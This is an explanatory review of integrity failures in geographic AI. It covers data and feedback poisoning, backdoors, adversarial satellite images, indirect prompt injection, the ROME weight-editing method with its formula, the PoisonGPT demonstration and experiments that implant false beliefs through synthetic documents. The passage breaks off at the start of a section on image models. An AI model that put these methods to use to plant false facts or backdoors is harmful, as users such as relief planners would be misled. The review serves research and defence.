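# Integrity failures in geographic AI: false geographic facts, misclassified infrastructure and missed disaster areas

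## What geographic AI does and what counts as an integrity failure

Geographic AI (GeoAI) applies machine learning to questions about places, such as where something is, what stands there and how the ground has changed. The field includes chatbots that answer questions about towns and borders, image software that finds buildings or floodwater in satellite pictures, and larger programs that plan relief routes or rank neighbourhoods by storm damage.

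All of these systems sometimes give wrong answers, for unrelated reasons. An integrity failure is a wrong output caused by something corrupt or false that the system relies on. This may be the training data, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves), the feedback developers use to improve the model, or the inputs it receives in use.

### Three kinds of system

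A language model such as ChatGPT learns to continue text, and its information about places comes from the text it trained on unless a developer connects it to a map or a database. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early survey, describes ChatGPT failing to produce the expected answer, "Washington, North Carolina", and also making an error about Washington State. The example is old, and current models would probably pass it, but when a model does get a place name wrong, the sentence still reads fluently and nothing in it marks the name as wrong.

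Image models analyze satellite or aerial images. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Cazares, 2026) distinguishes their main tasks. Classification gives one label to a whole scene, such as "residential buildings" or "annual crops". Segmentation labels every pixel, which lets a model trace the outline of a lake or a road. Detection draws a box around each object and labels its type, such as a pier or a warehouse.

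Many of these models now start from a geospatial foundation model, a large model that a well-funded organisation pre-trains on Earth-observation or other geographic data and that others adapt to many tasks. Prithvi-EO-2.0, from IBM and NASA, is one example. To pre-train it, the developers hide patches of satellite images and train the model to reconstruct them from the visible parts, which needs no human labels. They then discard the part that does the reconstructing. A user adds a new output stage to what remains and trains it on a small labelled set, a step called fine-tuning. Prithvi's images have a resolution of 30 metres, so each pixel covers 900 square metres, more than most houses, and a model like this is better suited to mapping floods and crops than single roofs.

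Other systems combine models with maps and databases. Cazares describes one in which a disaster manager asks for the neighbourhoods that a hurricane damaged most. A language model uses weather models and map data to find where the storm came ashore, then searches an archive for images taken afterwards. It runs an image model on them to detect buildings, scores each building's damage from none to high (or has another model do so), counts the damaged buildings in each census tract, and returns a ranked list of tracts. Cazares presents this as a vision of where the field is going, with a conceptual interface, and does not report how well such a system performs.

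### Integrity, and the two things it is not

Computer security traditionally protects three properties of information: confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see the information, so a chatbot that reveals someone's home address breaches it. Availability means that people can get the information when they need it, which they can't if a flood map won't load during a flood. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes authenticity, according to the US statutory definition reproduced by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A flood map that loads but shows a dry street where the water is two metres deep may have an integrity problem. Users are less likely to notice this than either of the other two problems.

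*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system produce the output an attacker wants, and it excludes inaccuracy without an attacker. This definition is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks but too narrow for geography, because a map can be false without anyone having attacked it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI models that represent and predict their surroundings, notes that authentic data can still be stale, incomplete or physically misleading. For example, a ten-year-old road survey may be exactly what the surveyors recorded, but a routing system that treats it as current is relying on something false, and its errors count as integrity failures in the wider sense.

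Suppose a system sends a relief truck over a bridge that does not exist. This could happen in three ways, and the driver could not tell which was responsible. First, someone may have altered the model to prefer that route. A model that someone has deliberately altered through its data, weights or feedback is a compromised model. Second, the model may be sound but the map wrong, because it still shows a bridge that the river carried away last year or because a vandal drew one in. Third, a sound model may have misread an accurate map. This last case is ordinary error and falls outside the definition of an integrity failure.

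An integrity failure can come from a compromised model, an outdated map or a model that cannot read maps, and each needs a different fix. The literature doesn't always distinguish these causes. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026) offers a hypothetical case in which a prototype plans flood relief over non-existent roads because its map layers are out of date. To show that the case is realistic, the paper cites a 2023 test by Roberts and colleagues, who asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to describe walking routes from annotated OpenStreetMap pictures. The model gave an incorrect, invented route in each of about 25 trials, whatever the location, marker style or type of map. This is good evidence of ordinary error in a 2023 model, but not of errors caused by outdated maps, since nothing in the result depended on the map's age. Better evidence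 on outdated records has to come from real events, such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Inspecting the model may not show whether someone planted the failure, either. Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result that a planted behaviour is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. An image model might overlook damaged houses under blue tarpaulins because someone trained it to, or because few such houses appeared in its training set. To tell which, an investigator would probably need both the model and records of where its data and weights came from.

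### From sensor to decision

On the morning after the hurricane makes landfall, a satellite passes over the coast and records reflected light. Its operator turns the readings into an image, attaches a time and coordinates, and stores it in an archive.

Corruption can first enter through the image itself. Someone can alter the file, replace it with a fabricated one, or attach the wrong date or position. A subtler alteration produces an adversarial example, which is an input that someone changes at the time of use so that an unaltered model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues note that the changed image often looks the same to a person as the original. Researchers have built adversarial examples against several kinds of satellite-image model, and *GeoThreat* (2026) lists attacks on scene classification, segmentation and the recognition of targets in radar images. These laboratory demonstrations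 show that the tested models have this weakness, but not how often anyone exploits it against a working service.

The image then goes to a model that was trained months earlier. Data poisoning is the corruption of training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. An attacker can poison a geographic model's data at two stages. The pre-training data is so large and comes from so many sources that no one inspects it item by item. The labelled set for fine-tuning is small enough to inspect, but because it is small, each wrong label may have more effect. Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. A tired annotator who marks roofless houses as intact teaches the model the same error as a saboteur would, though less consistently.

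Broad poisoning makes the whole model worse, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. Narrow poisoning changes the output only for a few chosen cases, or for a subpopulation whose members share some feature, so overall accuracy barely changes. Narrow poisoning is more worrying for a disaster map because a model could score well across a whole coast and still fail on one type of settlement.

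Attackers can also exploit published weights. The disaster agency in the example downloaded its pre-trained model. An attacker who can alter the weights, or who publishes their own model, can install a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a pattern, an object or, in a language model, a phrase. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists three routes for a backdoor: poisoned training data, a compromised pre-trained component and a maliciously altered model file. Data poisoning is therefore one way to plant a backdoor, though not all poisoning involves a trigger. An adversarial example differs from both because it leaves the model unchanged.

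Fine-tuning on clean local data does not reliably remove the problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite research demonstrations in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted after users fine-tuned them, and others in which they persisted through additional safety training. These findings matter for the "separation of duties" that Cazares recommends, in which large organisations pre-train models and domain experts adapt them. Cazares counts this as a security advantage because the provider never sees the experts' labels or learns what they are looking for. That helps confidentiality, but the arrangement is a disadvantage for integrity because the experts depend on weights that they did not make and whose training data they mostly cannot examine.

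Once the trained model has scored the buildings, the system needs reference data to turn the scores into a ranking. Reference data are the maps, databases and field records that the system treats as true, such as census tract boundaries and gazetteers, which are databases of place names with their locations and types. If a tract boundary is wrong, the system assigns damage to the wrong tract even when the image model detects the damage correctly. Workflows run by a language model are also exposed to indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such a model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so text that an attacker places in a document or web page can act as a command.

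The manager reads the ranked list and sends crews to the tracts at the top. Analysts can then use what the crews find to mark detections as right or wrong, and developers use the marks to train the next version. Sometimes feedback reaches the model much sooner. Cazares describes a method in which a small classifier learns from a handful of the analyst's labelled examples while the analyst works. Feedback can also come from another AI system that grades outputs automatically. Anyone who can supply false feedback, whether human or automated, can influence what the model learns without access to its original training data or its files.

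By this stage a list of tracts, with a damage count for each, has replaced the original image. A reader can't tell from the list whether a low count means that there was little damage, that the model missed it, or that a boundary was in the wrong place.

### Missed damage and false damage

A damage map can miss destroyed buildings or mark intact ones as destroyed, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 buildings, a hurricane destroys 200. A model maps the damage, and field teams then visit every building.

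| | Destroyed on the ground | Standing on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Map shows destroyed** | 150, correct | 30, errors of commission |
| **Map shows standing** | 50, errors of omission | 770, correct |

Omission error is the share of real cases that the map fails to show. Here the map misses 50 of the 200 destroyed buildings, so the omission error is 25 per cent. Commission error is the share of mapped cases that are not real. Of the 180 buildings that the map shows as destroyed, 30 were not, so the commission error is about 17 per cent. The different denominators, 200 real cases and 180 mapped ones, are a common source of confusion. UCGIS's *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, a reference entry for geographic information specialists, defines both errors by area instead of by count. It also gives their complements, which are producer's accuracy for omission (here 75 per cent)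 and user's accuracy for commission (about 83 per cent).

The map of the invented town is right about 920 buildings in 1,000, but high overall accuracy can hide serious omissions. A map that showed every building as standing would still be right about 800, even though it missed every destroyed building, an omission error of 100 per cent. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A crew sent to an intact house because of an error of commission will discover the mistake, but nobody is sent after an error of omission, so it can go undiscovered for as long as people rely on the map.

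Both rates depend on accurate reference data. In a review of fifty years of land-cover mapping, Stehman and Foody note that practitioners have consistently recognised the need for high-quality reference data. Suppose the storm also destroyed 60 buildings in an informal settlement missing from the town's official records, and the map shows none of them because of that gap. Field teams working from the official list would never visit the settlement, so the table would still give an omission error of 25 per cent. The real figure would be 110 missed out of 260, or about 42 per cent.

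### The 2023 warning about poisoned feedback

Feedback has had less attention in geography than images or training data. Rao, Mai, Gao and Janowicz (2023) gave an early and explicit warning about feedback in *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, a short vision paper that sets out problems and research directions but reports no experiment.

The paper covers the stages of a geographic foundation model's life: pre-training, fine-tuning, serving the model to users (alone or connected to outside tools), interaction through prompts, and feedback. Most of the risks it describes concern privacy. A model might memorise home addresses from its training text, or name the residents of a building when someone uploads a photograph of it. Malicious prompts might extract private records from a connected database. Even Rao and colleagues' example of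 harm from poisoned fine-tuning data is a model that reveals where people live.

In the passage on feedback, by contrast, the harm is a false statement. Rao and colleagues consider two training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI system supplies the judgements. Rao and colleagues argue that attackers could submit large amounts of misleading feedback, or poison the reward signal to plant a backdoor. The model could then produce false geographical knowledge, discriminatory remarks about places, or controversial geopolitical statements.

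The mechanism is plausible because the basic procedure includes no fact-checking. If enough raters prefer an answer that puts a town in the wrong country, the scoring model will score it higher, and training will favor it. Research outside geography also offers some support. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoned human feedback installed a phrase that switched off a language model's restrictions. This shows that feedback can install a backdoor, but not that it can install a chosen false fact about a place, which may be easier or harder.

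The three harms on the list also need different tests. An evaluator can check whether a river has a bridge, but authorities disagree about which state a disputed peninsula belongs to. A change in a model's answer about the peninsula might therefore reflect an attack, a change of company policy or a change in the mix of raters.

Rao and colleagues ask how defenders can find out whether, when, where and how someone has corrupted the feedback, and how they can recover afterwards. They suggest analysing the distribution of feedback, watching the reward curve during training, saving the weights regularly so that developers can go back to an earlier state, and comparing versions of the model on a benchmark of geographic common sense. Analysing the distribution should help against a crowd of false raters, who are likely to leave a statistical trace. Watching the reward curve looks less useful, because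 if the attacker has corrupted the scoring itself, the curve can rise normally while the model learns to give the answers that the corrupted scoring rewards.

Connecting a model to outside sources might limit the damage. Rao and colleagues note that retrieving geographic information can make a model's answers more truthful and timely. A language model that checks a gazetteer might override false information from its training, but the answer then depends on the gazetteer and on whether the model gives it priority.

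The warning has a credible mechanism, but it is still a conjecture when applied to geography. To confirm it, researchers would have to show how much false feedback it takes to change a geographic answer, whether the change is confined to one place or spreads to neighbouring facts, and whether it survives further training. Image models need separate evidence, because the paper's examples of poisoned feedback are all text. The paper also doesn't name a case in which anyone has poisoned the feedback of a geographic system in use.

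## How language models come to state false geographic facts

When a language model puts a town in the wrong country, someone may have altered the model, but more likely it never learned where the town is. To tell these cases apart, an investigator first has to know what unaltered models get wrong.

### What unaltered models get wrong

*The World As Large Language Models See It* (Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on coordinates and elevations in Austria. The coordinates contained both random errors, which scatter around the true position, and systematic errors, which shift positions in a consistent direction. The models reproduced the country's broad relief but tended to underestimate elevations. Such underestimates are harmless in casual use but matter if someone relies on them to decide which villages a flood will reach.

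Larger models did better in *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), which tested geographic knowledge and reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on the benchmark, while Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (weights) came close only when they could work through intermediate steps before answering. Neither study covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which probably make fewer such errors.

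Models can also name places that are not in the text they are given. In 2023, *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence* tested how well several models could pick out addresses, roads and districts in tweets from Hurricane Harvey. GPT-3 had the lowest omission error, meaning that it found a larger share of the real locations than any other method tested. Its commission error was high, because a model that generates its answer can produce a location that is absent from the tweet. GPT-3 is obsolete, but current chatbots still generate their answers the same way.

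Accuracy may also depend on the region, though recent results disagree. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi designed WorldBench (2024) to measure such differences. *ListQA* (2026) tests how well models produce factual lists drawn from Wikipedia. Models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content and best on content from the Americas and Europe. North America supplies 78 per cent of the questions, so the overall score is a poor measure of accuracy in the regions where the models are weakest.

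*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Velvet-14B, a fairly small model, correctly answered 66 per cent of the paper's questions about Africa and 59 per cent of those about Europe. Apertus-8B answered 68 and 59 per cent correctly. The gap is too large to be sampling noise, but it may have more to do with the questions than with the models. The set has more than twelve times as many questions about Europe as about Africa, and people who write that many questions about one continent probably include more obscure ones. Both tests also count facts about a continent's people and history, so they don't establish whether models are worse at locating African towns than European ones.

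A language model's answer about disputed territory can change with the language of the question. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4 and models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States on four East Asian disputes. Two of the disputes are over islands, one between South Korea and Japan (Dokdo or Takeshima) and one between Japan and China (Senkaku or Diaoyu). Answers often favoured Korea when the question was in Korean, but rarely favoured Japan when it was in Japanese. The Korean model's answers favoured Korea whatever the language of the question. Open questions produced the most non-committal answers.

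BorderLines, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, is an earlier test of the same problem. According to *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025), it contains questions about who a territory belongs to, in English and in the languages of two claimants, and records which country controls the territory. The 2025 paper also describes a method in which the model reasons through the competing arguments in documents it has looked up. With GPT-4o, this method made answers more consistent than ordinary document lookup, with reported gains of 15 and 19.6 per cent.

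A test can check which country controls an island but not which one rightfully owns it, so consistent answers about ownership are not necessarily true. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit that includes claims to Crimea, therefore labels each test statement as pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian without classifying it as true or false. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) translates its questions about the Aegean islands into both Turkish and Greek. Different answers in the two languages are not in themselves evidence of tampering, because the Turkish and Greek texts a model learned from probably disagree too.

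### Changing one fact in the weights

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can change a single fact directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to find out where a model stores its facts and to help developers correct mistakes.

A fact can be written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Eiffel Tower", "is located in the city of" and "Paris". A GPT-style model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own.

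Meng and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that matter for a fact by running a sentence through it, then running it again with the subject scrambled so that the model got the answer wrong. In the second run, they restored the original vectors one place at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 factual statements, one decisive place was the MLP in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Eiffel Tower". They hypothesize that these MLPs look up what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

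The edit treats one such MLP as a store of keys and values. The first half of the MLP turns the subject into a key. The second half is a matrix, W, which multiplies the key to give a value, a vector that carries information about the subject. Changing a fact then means making the old key produce a new value while disturbing the other entries as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖, subject to Ŵkₑ = vₑ

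The solution is:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the matrix before the edit and Ŵ the matrix after it.
- K holds the keys already in the store, one per column, and V holds their values in the same order.
- kₑ is the key of the subject to edit, and vₑ is the value that the editor wants it to produce.
- C is KKᵀ, which describes how the existing keys vary together. Meng and colleagues estimate it by running Wikipedia text through the model. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
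- Λ is a column of numbers that sets the direction and size of the change in the output.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row or a row into a column, and ‖ ‖ measures the total size of the errors.

Multiplying the solution by kₑ and applying the condition Ŵkₑ = vₑ gives Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ). The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the model gives now, and the denominator is a single number that scales it. The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

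To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an editor first computes a key for the tower. The editor runs several snippets of text that end in "Eiffel Tower" through the model and averages the keys that the chosen MLP produces at the last token. The editor then searches for a new value, a vector that would make "Rome" the likely continuation of "Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" if the MLP produced it at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. The weights change only in the last step, when the editor puts the key and value into the formula and replaces W with Ŵ.

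The formula also gives an edit's side effects on other subjects. The output for a subject with key k changes by the same difference, vₑ − Wkₑ, multiplied by kₑᵀC⁻¹k / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ. In an invented example, C is the identity matrix, so C⁻¹ has no effect, and the keys are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0.6, 0.8) for the Louvre. The Louvre's output then gets 60 per cent of the change that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, while a subject with key (0, 1) gets none. Real keys have thousands of numbers and most pairs overlap far less, but an edit to one place could still affect others with similar keys. Places that share a name, such as the Springfields in the United States, seem especially likely to be affected.

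Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they wrote for the test. Each statement comes with rewordings and with questions about neighbouring subjects whose old answer is still right, such as "Paris" for the Louvre. The table gives the results in per cent for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. In the table, "fine-tuning" means ordinary further training on the false statement.

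| | Prefers the false answer | Prefers it when reworded | Keeps the true answer for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL, unedited** | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| **GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned** | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| **GPT-2 XL, ROME** | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| **GPT-J, unedited** | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| **GPT-J, fine-tuned** | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| **GPT-J, ROME** | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning GPT-J on the false statement nearly always worked, but it also made the model wrong about most neighbouring facts, which would make the tampering easy to notice. ROME worked just as well and lowered the score on neighbouring facts by only about four points. These scores slightly overstate how well every method works, because they record only which of two answers the model rates as more probable, and a model that rates Rome above Paris can still write something else.

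### PoisonGPT

In 2023 Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to certify where models come from, staged a supply-chain attack. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it would answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI, GPT-J's real developer.

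They ran the original and the altered model on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and found a 0.1 per cent difference in accuracy. They concluded that standard benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. This is probably right, but ToxiGen is weak evidence for it. The benchmark doesn't cover the moon landing, so it could only have detected an edit that damaged the model in general. They reported no other benchmark, so their article doesn't show how the altered model would have done on a history test.

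Arithmetic gives a better argument for the same conclusion. If one question on a 1,000-question history test is about the moon landing, the edit lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point. If a 10,000-question geography test mentions an altered town once, the score falls by a hundredth of a point, which is less than its ordinary variation. An overall score therefore can't reveal a single changed fact, and tests for edited facts can't rely on it. Huynh and Hardouin also overstate the edited model's accuracy when they say it is accurate on everything except the target. When Meng and colleagues tested ROME edits on the same model, the edits corrupted some neighbouring facts.

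PoisonGPT was a demonstration on a public platform, and there is no sign that it misled anyone who relied on it. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, and Huynh called the model an educational example with little impact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company admitted what it was. The false name was the weaker part of the attack, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to Hugging Face under the real name, so a victim would have had to overlook the missing letter.

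The planted falsehood was about history, but the Eiffel Tower edit worked on the same model with the same method, so a false location would probably have been no harder to plant.

### Training on false documents

Editing a model's weights requires a copy of them. Another method is to put false text in the data a model learns from. Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied how well this works when the person doing it controls the training (*Believe It or Not*, 2025). They were interested in safety research, where developers might want to control what a model treats as true. They call the implanted claims "beliefs" and test for them mainly by checking whether the model behaves as if the claims were true.

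To implant a false claim in a target model, researchers started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. A language model then wrote thousands of varied documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up the claim in every conversation. In the main experiments, they implanted 24 false claims one at a time in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 false documents for each.

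The claims ranged from a plausible news item that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to an absurd law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Others, such as a claim about how Roman concrete repairs itself, fell in between. For most of the claims, the trained model stated the falsehood when asked and maintained it when challenged. Telling the model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, made it state the falsehoods only slightly less often. When a second model pointed out contradictions over four turns of conversation, the trained model often defended the falsehood with details from the false documents.

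Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would correct implanted false facts. In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, it had almost no effect up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model began to repeat itself. In one case the model's reasoning included the fact that most recipes bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still the implanted 450°F. This gives reason to doubt that better reasoning will correct false facts by itself, though the test covered only six claims and one model.

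The absurd claims were less stable. The model trained on the altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. High scores on the most plausible news items owe less to the training, because the true events had been surprising and the unaltered model already favoured many of the false versions.

Most false geographic claims that an attacker might want to implant are probably fairly plausible given the rest of a model's training data. That data includes many documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but perhaps only a handful that assign a particular village to its district, and nothing else in it would contradict a different district. Slocum and colleagues expect obscure knowledge to be easier to override than entrenched knowledge. If so, the places at most risk are those with little written about them,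 where wrong answers are also hard to recognise.

Half of the training documents in these experiments were false. Nobody planting pages on the public web could get near that share of a large model's training data, so the question is how few false documents are enough.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that surprisingly few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents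 made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would have made larger models safer. The same pattern held for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and for one planted during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

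None of these backdoors changed a fact, and there is good reason to doubt that 250 documents would be enough to do so. The model has never seen the trigger phrase before, so no other document conflicts with what the attacker puts after it, but a false location for a well-known city conflicts with every document that gives the true one. Earlier work cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that which claim a model adopts depends on how often each one appears and how trustworthy its source looks. If so, an attacker should need more false documents when there are more true ones. The number might be enormous for a famous landmark, while 250 might be more than enough for a village with ten mentions on the whole web. No experiment described here has tested this.

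### False feedback and false sources

Feedback may be another route, but for geography this is still a conjecture by Rao and colleagues. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) classifies attacks by the stage they target and gives feedback its own category. However, the example that Vassilev and colleagues cite removed a model's restrictions and did not change any facts.

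Dishonest feedback is probably most dangerous where a model already gives inconsistent answers, because raters mostly choose between answers the model has written. If the model never says that Marseille is in Spain, raters cannot reward it for saying so. If it sometimes places a small town in one district and sometimes in another, a modest number of dishonest raters could push it towards the wrong one. Disputed territories also look vulnerable, since models already give more than one answer about them. This is an inference from the procedure rather than a finding, and an attacker who can submit their own written answers for comparison would not be limited to what the model already says.

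False facts can enter through retrieval without any change to the model. Many chatbots now search the web or a document store when someone asks a question, and add what they find to the prompt. If the retrieved page puts a bridge in the wrong place, even a sound model may repeat the error. The review of poisoning attacks also treats this as a separate category.

Slocum and colleagues tested how readily models accept false claims in a prompt, alongside document training. They had a language model write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. Models given this prompt used the false claim in their answers and in practical tasks such as writing code, though less so when the claim was absurd. They often gave the claim up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen the effect by training models to accept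 whatever facts their prompt supplied. This worked better than a plain prompt, but the models still gave way to push-back over several turns more than models trained on documents about one specific claim did.

This fragility is only partly reassuring, because a person who asks for the nearest open hospital doesn't spend four turns arguing that the answer is wrong. However, both experiments put the falsehood in a privileged position in the prompt, and a model may be less likely to repeat a falsehood from a stray web page, especially if other retrieved pages contradict it. The practical advantage of retrieval is that the error is outside the model, so the next answer can be right once someone corrects the page. Until then, checking the answer against a gazetteer can catch the error.

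### How far a false fact spreads

If a model's location for the Eiffel Tower changes from Paris to Rome, its related answers should change too. It should place the tower in Italy, near the Vatican, and give its distance from the Louvre as about 1,100 kilometres instead of about three. Unrelated answers should stay the same. For example, if the model can also locate 50 other places, the change should affect the 50 distances between the tower and those places, but not the 1,225 distances among them.

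Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, after a 2023 paper by Cohen and colleagues that proposed a way to evaluate them. Slocum and colleagues describe that work as testing simple logical implications of an edit. This matters in practice because a falsehood that doesn't carry over to related facts leaves contradictions that a questioner can find.

After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model placed the tower across from the Vatican and answered a question about getting there from Berlin with a train to Rome, though it gave a journey time of under six hours, which is far too short. They also measured how closely edited models' text resembled text about things that really have the new property, such as landmarks in Rome. Over the whole test set, the similarity for GPT-J rose from 29.8 to 43.0 after editing, on a scale where 100 means identical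 wording. But the measure compares vocabulary, so a mention of the Colosseum raises the score even if every distance in the passage is wrong. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible details that have no basis, and say that they did not investigate spatial knowledge.

Whether an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome or Paris also depends on the wording of the prompt. *But is it really in Rome*, a set of small informal tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J published on the forum LessWrong, found that the models placed the tower in Rome only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt was about Rome but didn't name the tower, they answered with the Colosseum, as they would have before the edit. When a prompt was about Paris, they still placed the Eiffel Tower there.

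This is because the formula attaches a new value to the key for "Eiffel Tower", and a sentence that begins with Rome produces a different key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement reversed, so changing both takes two edits.

Alternative names cause similar trouble. In the LessWrong tests, an edit to where "cheese" comes from did not change the answer for the French word "fromage", but sometimes changed the answer for cheddar or gouda. Many places have several names, and an edit to "Londonderry" might well not change answers about "Derry". An edit can also fail to carry over to descriptions. After an edit to the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model gave the false answer when the prompt named her and the true one when it identified her through a film she had been in.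 A relief worker who asks about "the bridge north of the market" may get a true answer from a model that gives a false one when asked about the same bridge by name.

One false fact can also cause errors about unrelated subjects. The same post describes an edit that made a model place the Louvre in Rome. The model then completed a sentence about where Barack Obama comes from with "Rome" because the Louvre had been mentioned just before.

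These tests used old and fairly weak models, but Slocum and colleagues got similar results with a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave edited models tasks in which the false claim mattered only indirectly. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the models to write software for a smart oven, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim but not the others. This may be partly due to the test, because AlphaEdit takes one short statement at a time and Slocum and colleagues had to break each long description into many of them.

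Models trained on false documents did much better at the same tasks. They used the false temperature in their code and estimates, and the model trained on an altered law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Slocum and colleagues attribute much of this to the variety of the documents, because the claim spread less when models were trained on rewordings of a single text. The spread probably has limits. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study of models trained on political conversations, found that the effect faded as questions moved further from the training subject, though it still appeared in some practical tasks.

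Slocum and colleagues' main examples concern baking, physics and news, so the effect of document training on a model's geographic answers can only be inferred. A model trained on thousands of varied documents that place a town across the border would probably also give the wrong currency and emergency number, because such documents would mention or imply them. Distances are harder to predict. Few documents state how far a small town is from each of its neighbours, and the unaltered models in the Austrian test were already poor at coordinates. A wrong distance might come from the implanted claim or from the model's ordinary weakness, and a single answer would not be enough to tell which.

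The consequences of a false fact can also be ambiguous. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, someone may have moved it there or Gustave Eiffel's company may have built it there, and these two histories have different implications for the 1889 world's fair in Paris. Slocum and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by describing the imagined world in detail before they generate any documents. A weight edit doesn't specify these details, so the model's answers about them may differ from one prompt to the next.

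## How image models come to misclassify infrastructure

Image models compute their answers from pixels, so someone who wants a bridge to disappear from a map can interfere with a model's training or change the pixels it receives. Researchers have done both with satellite and aerial images, mostly in digital experiments. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and the highest usually depended on more control over the data or the image than a real attacker is likely to have.

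### From pixels to labels

Most of the models in these experiments are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image. Each filter produces a high value where the pixels match a particular pattern. Brewer (2022) explains in *Deep Learning from Space* that the first layer might detect edges, the second simple shapes, and deeper layers more complex features.

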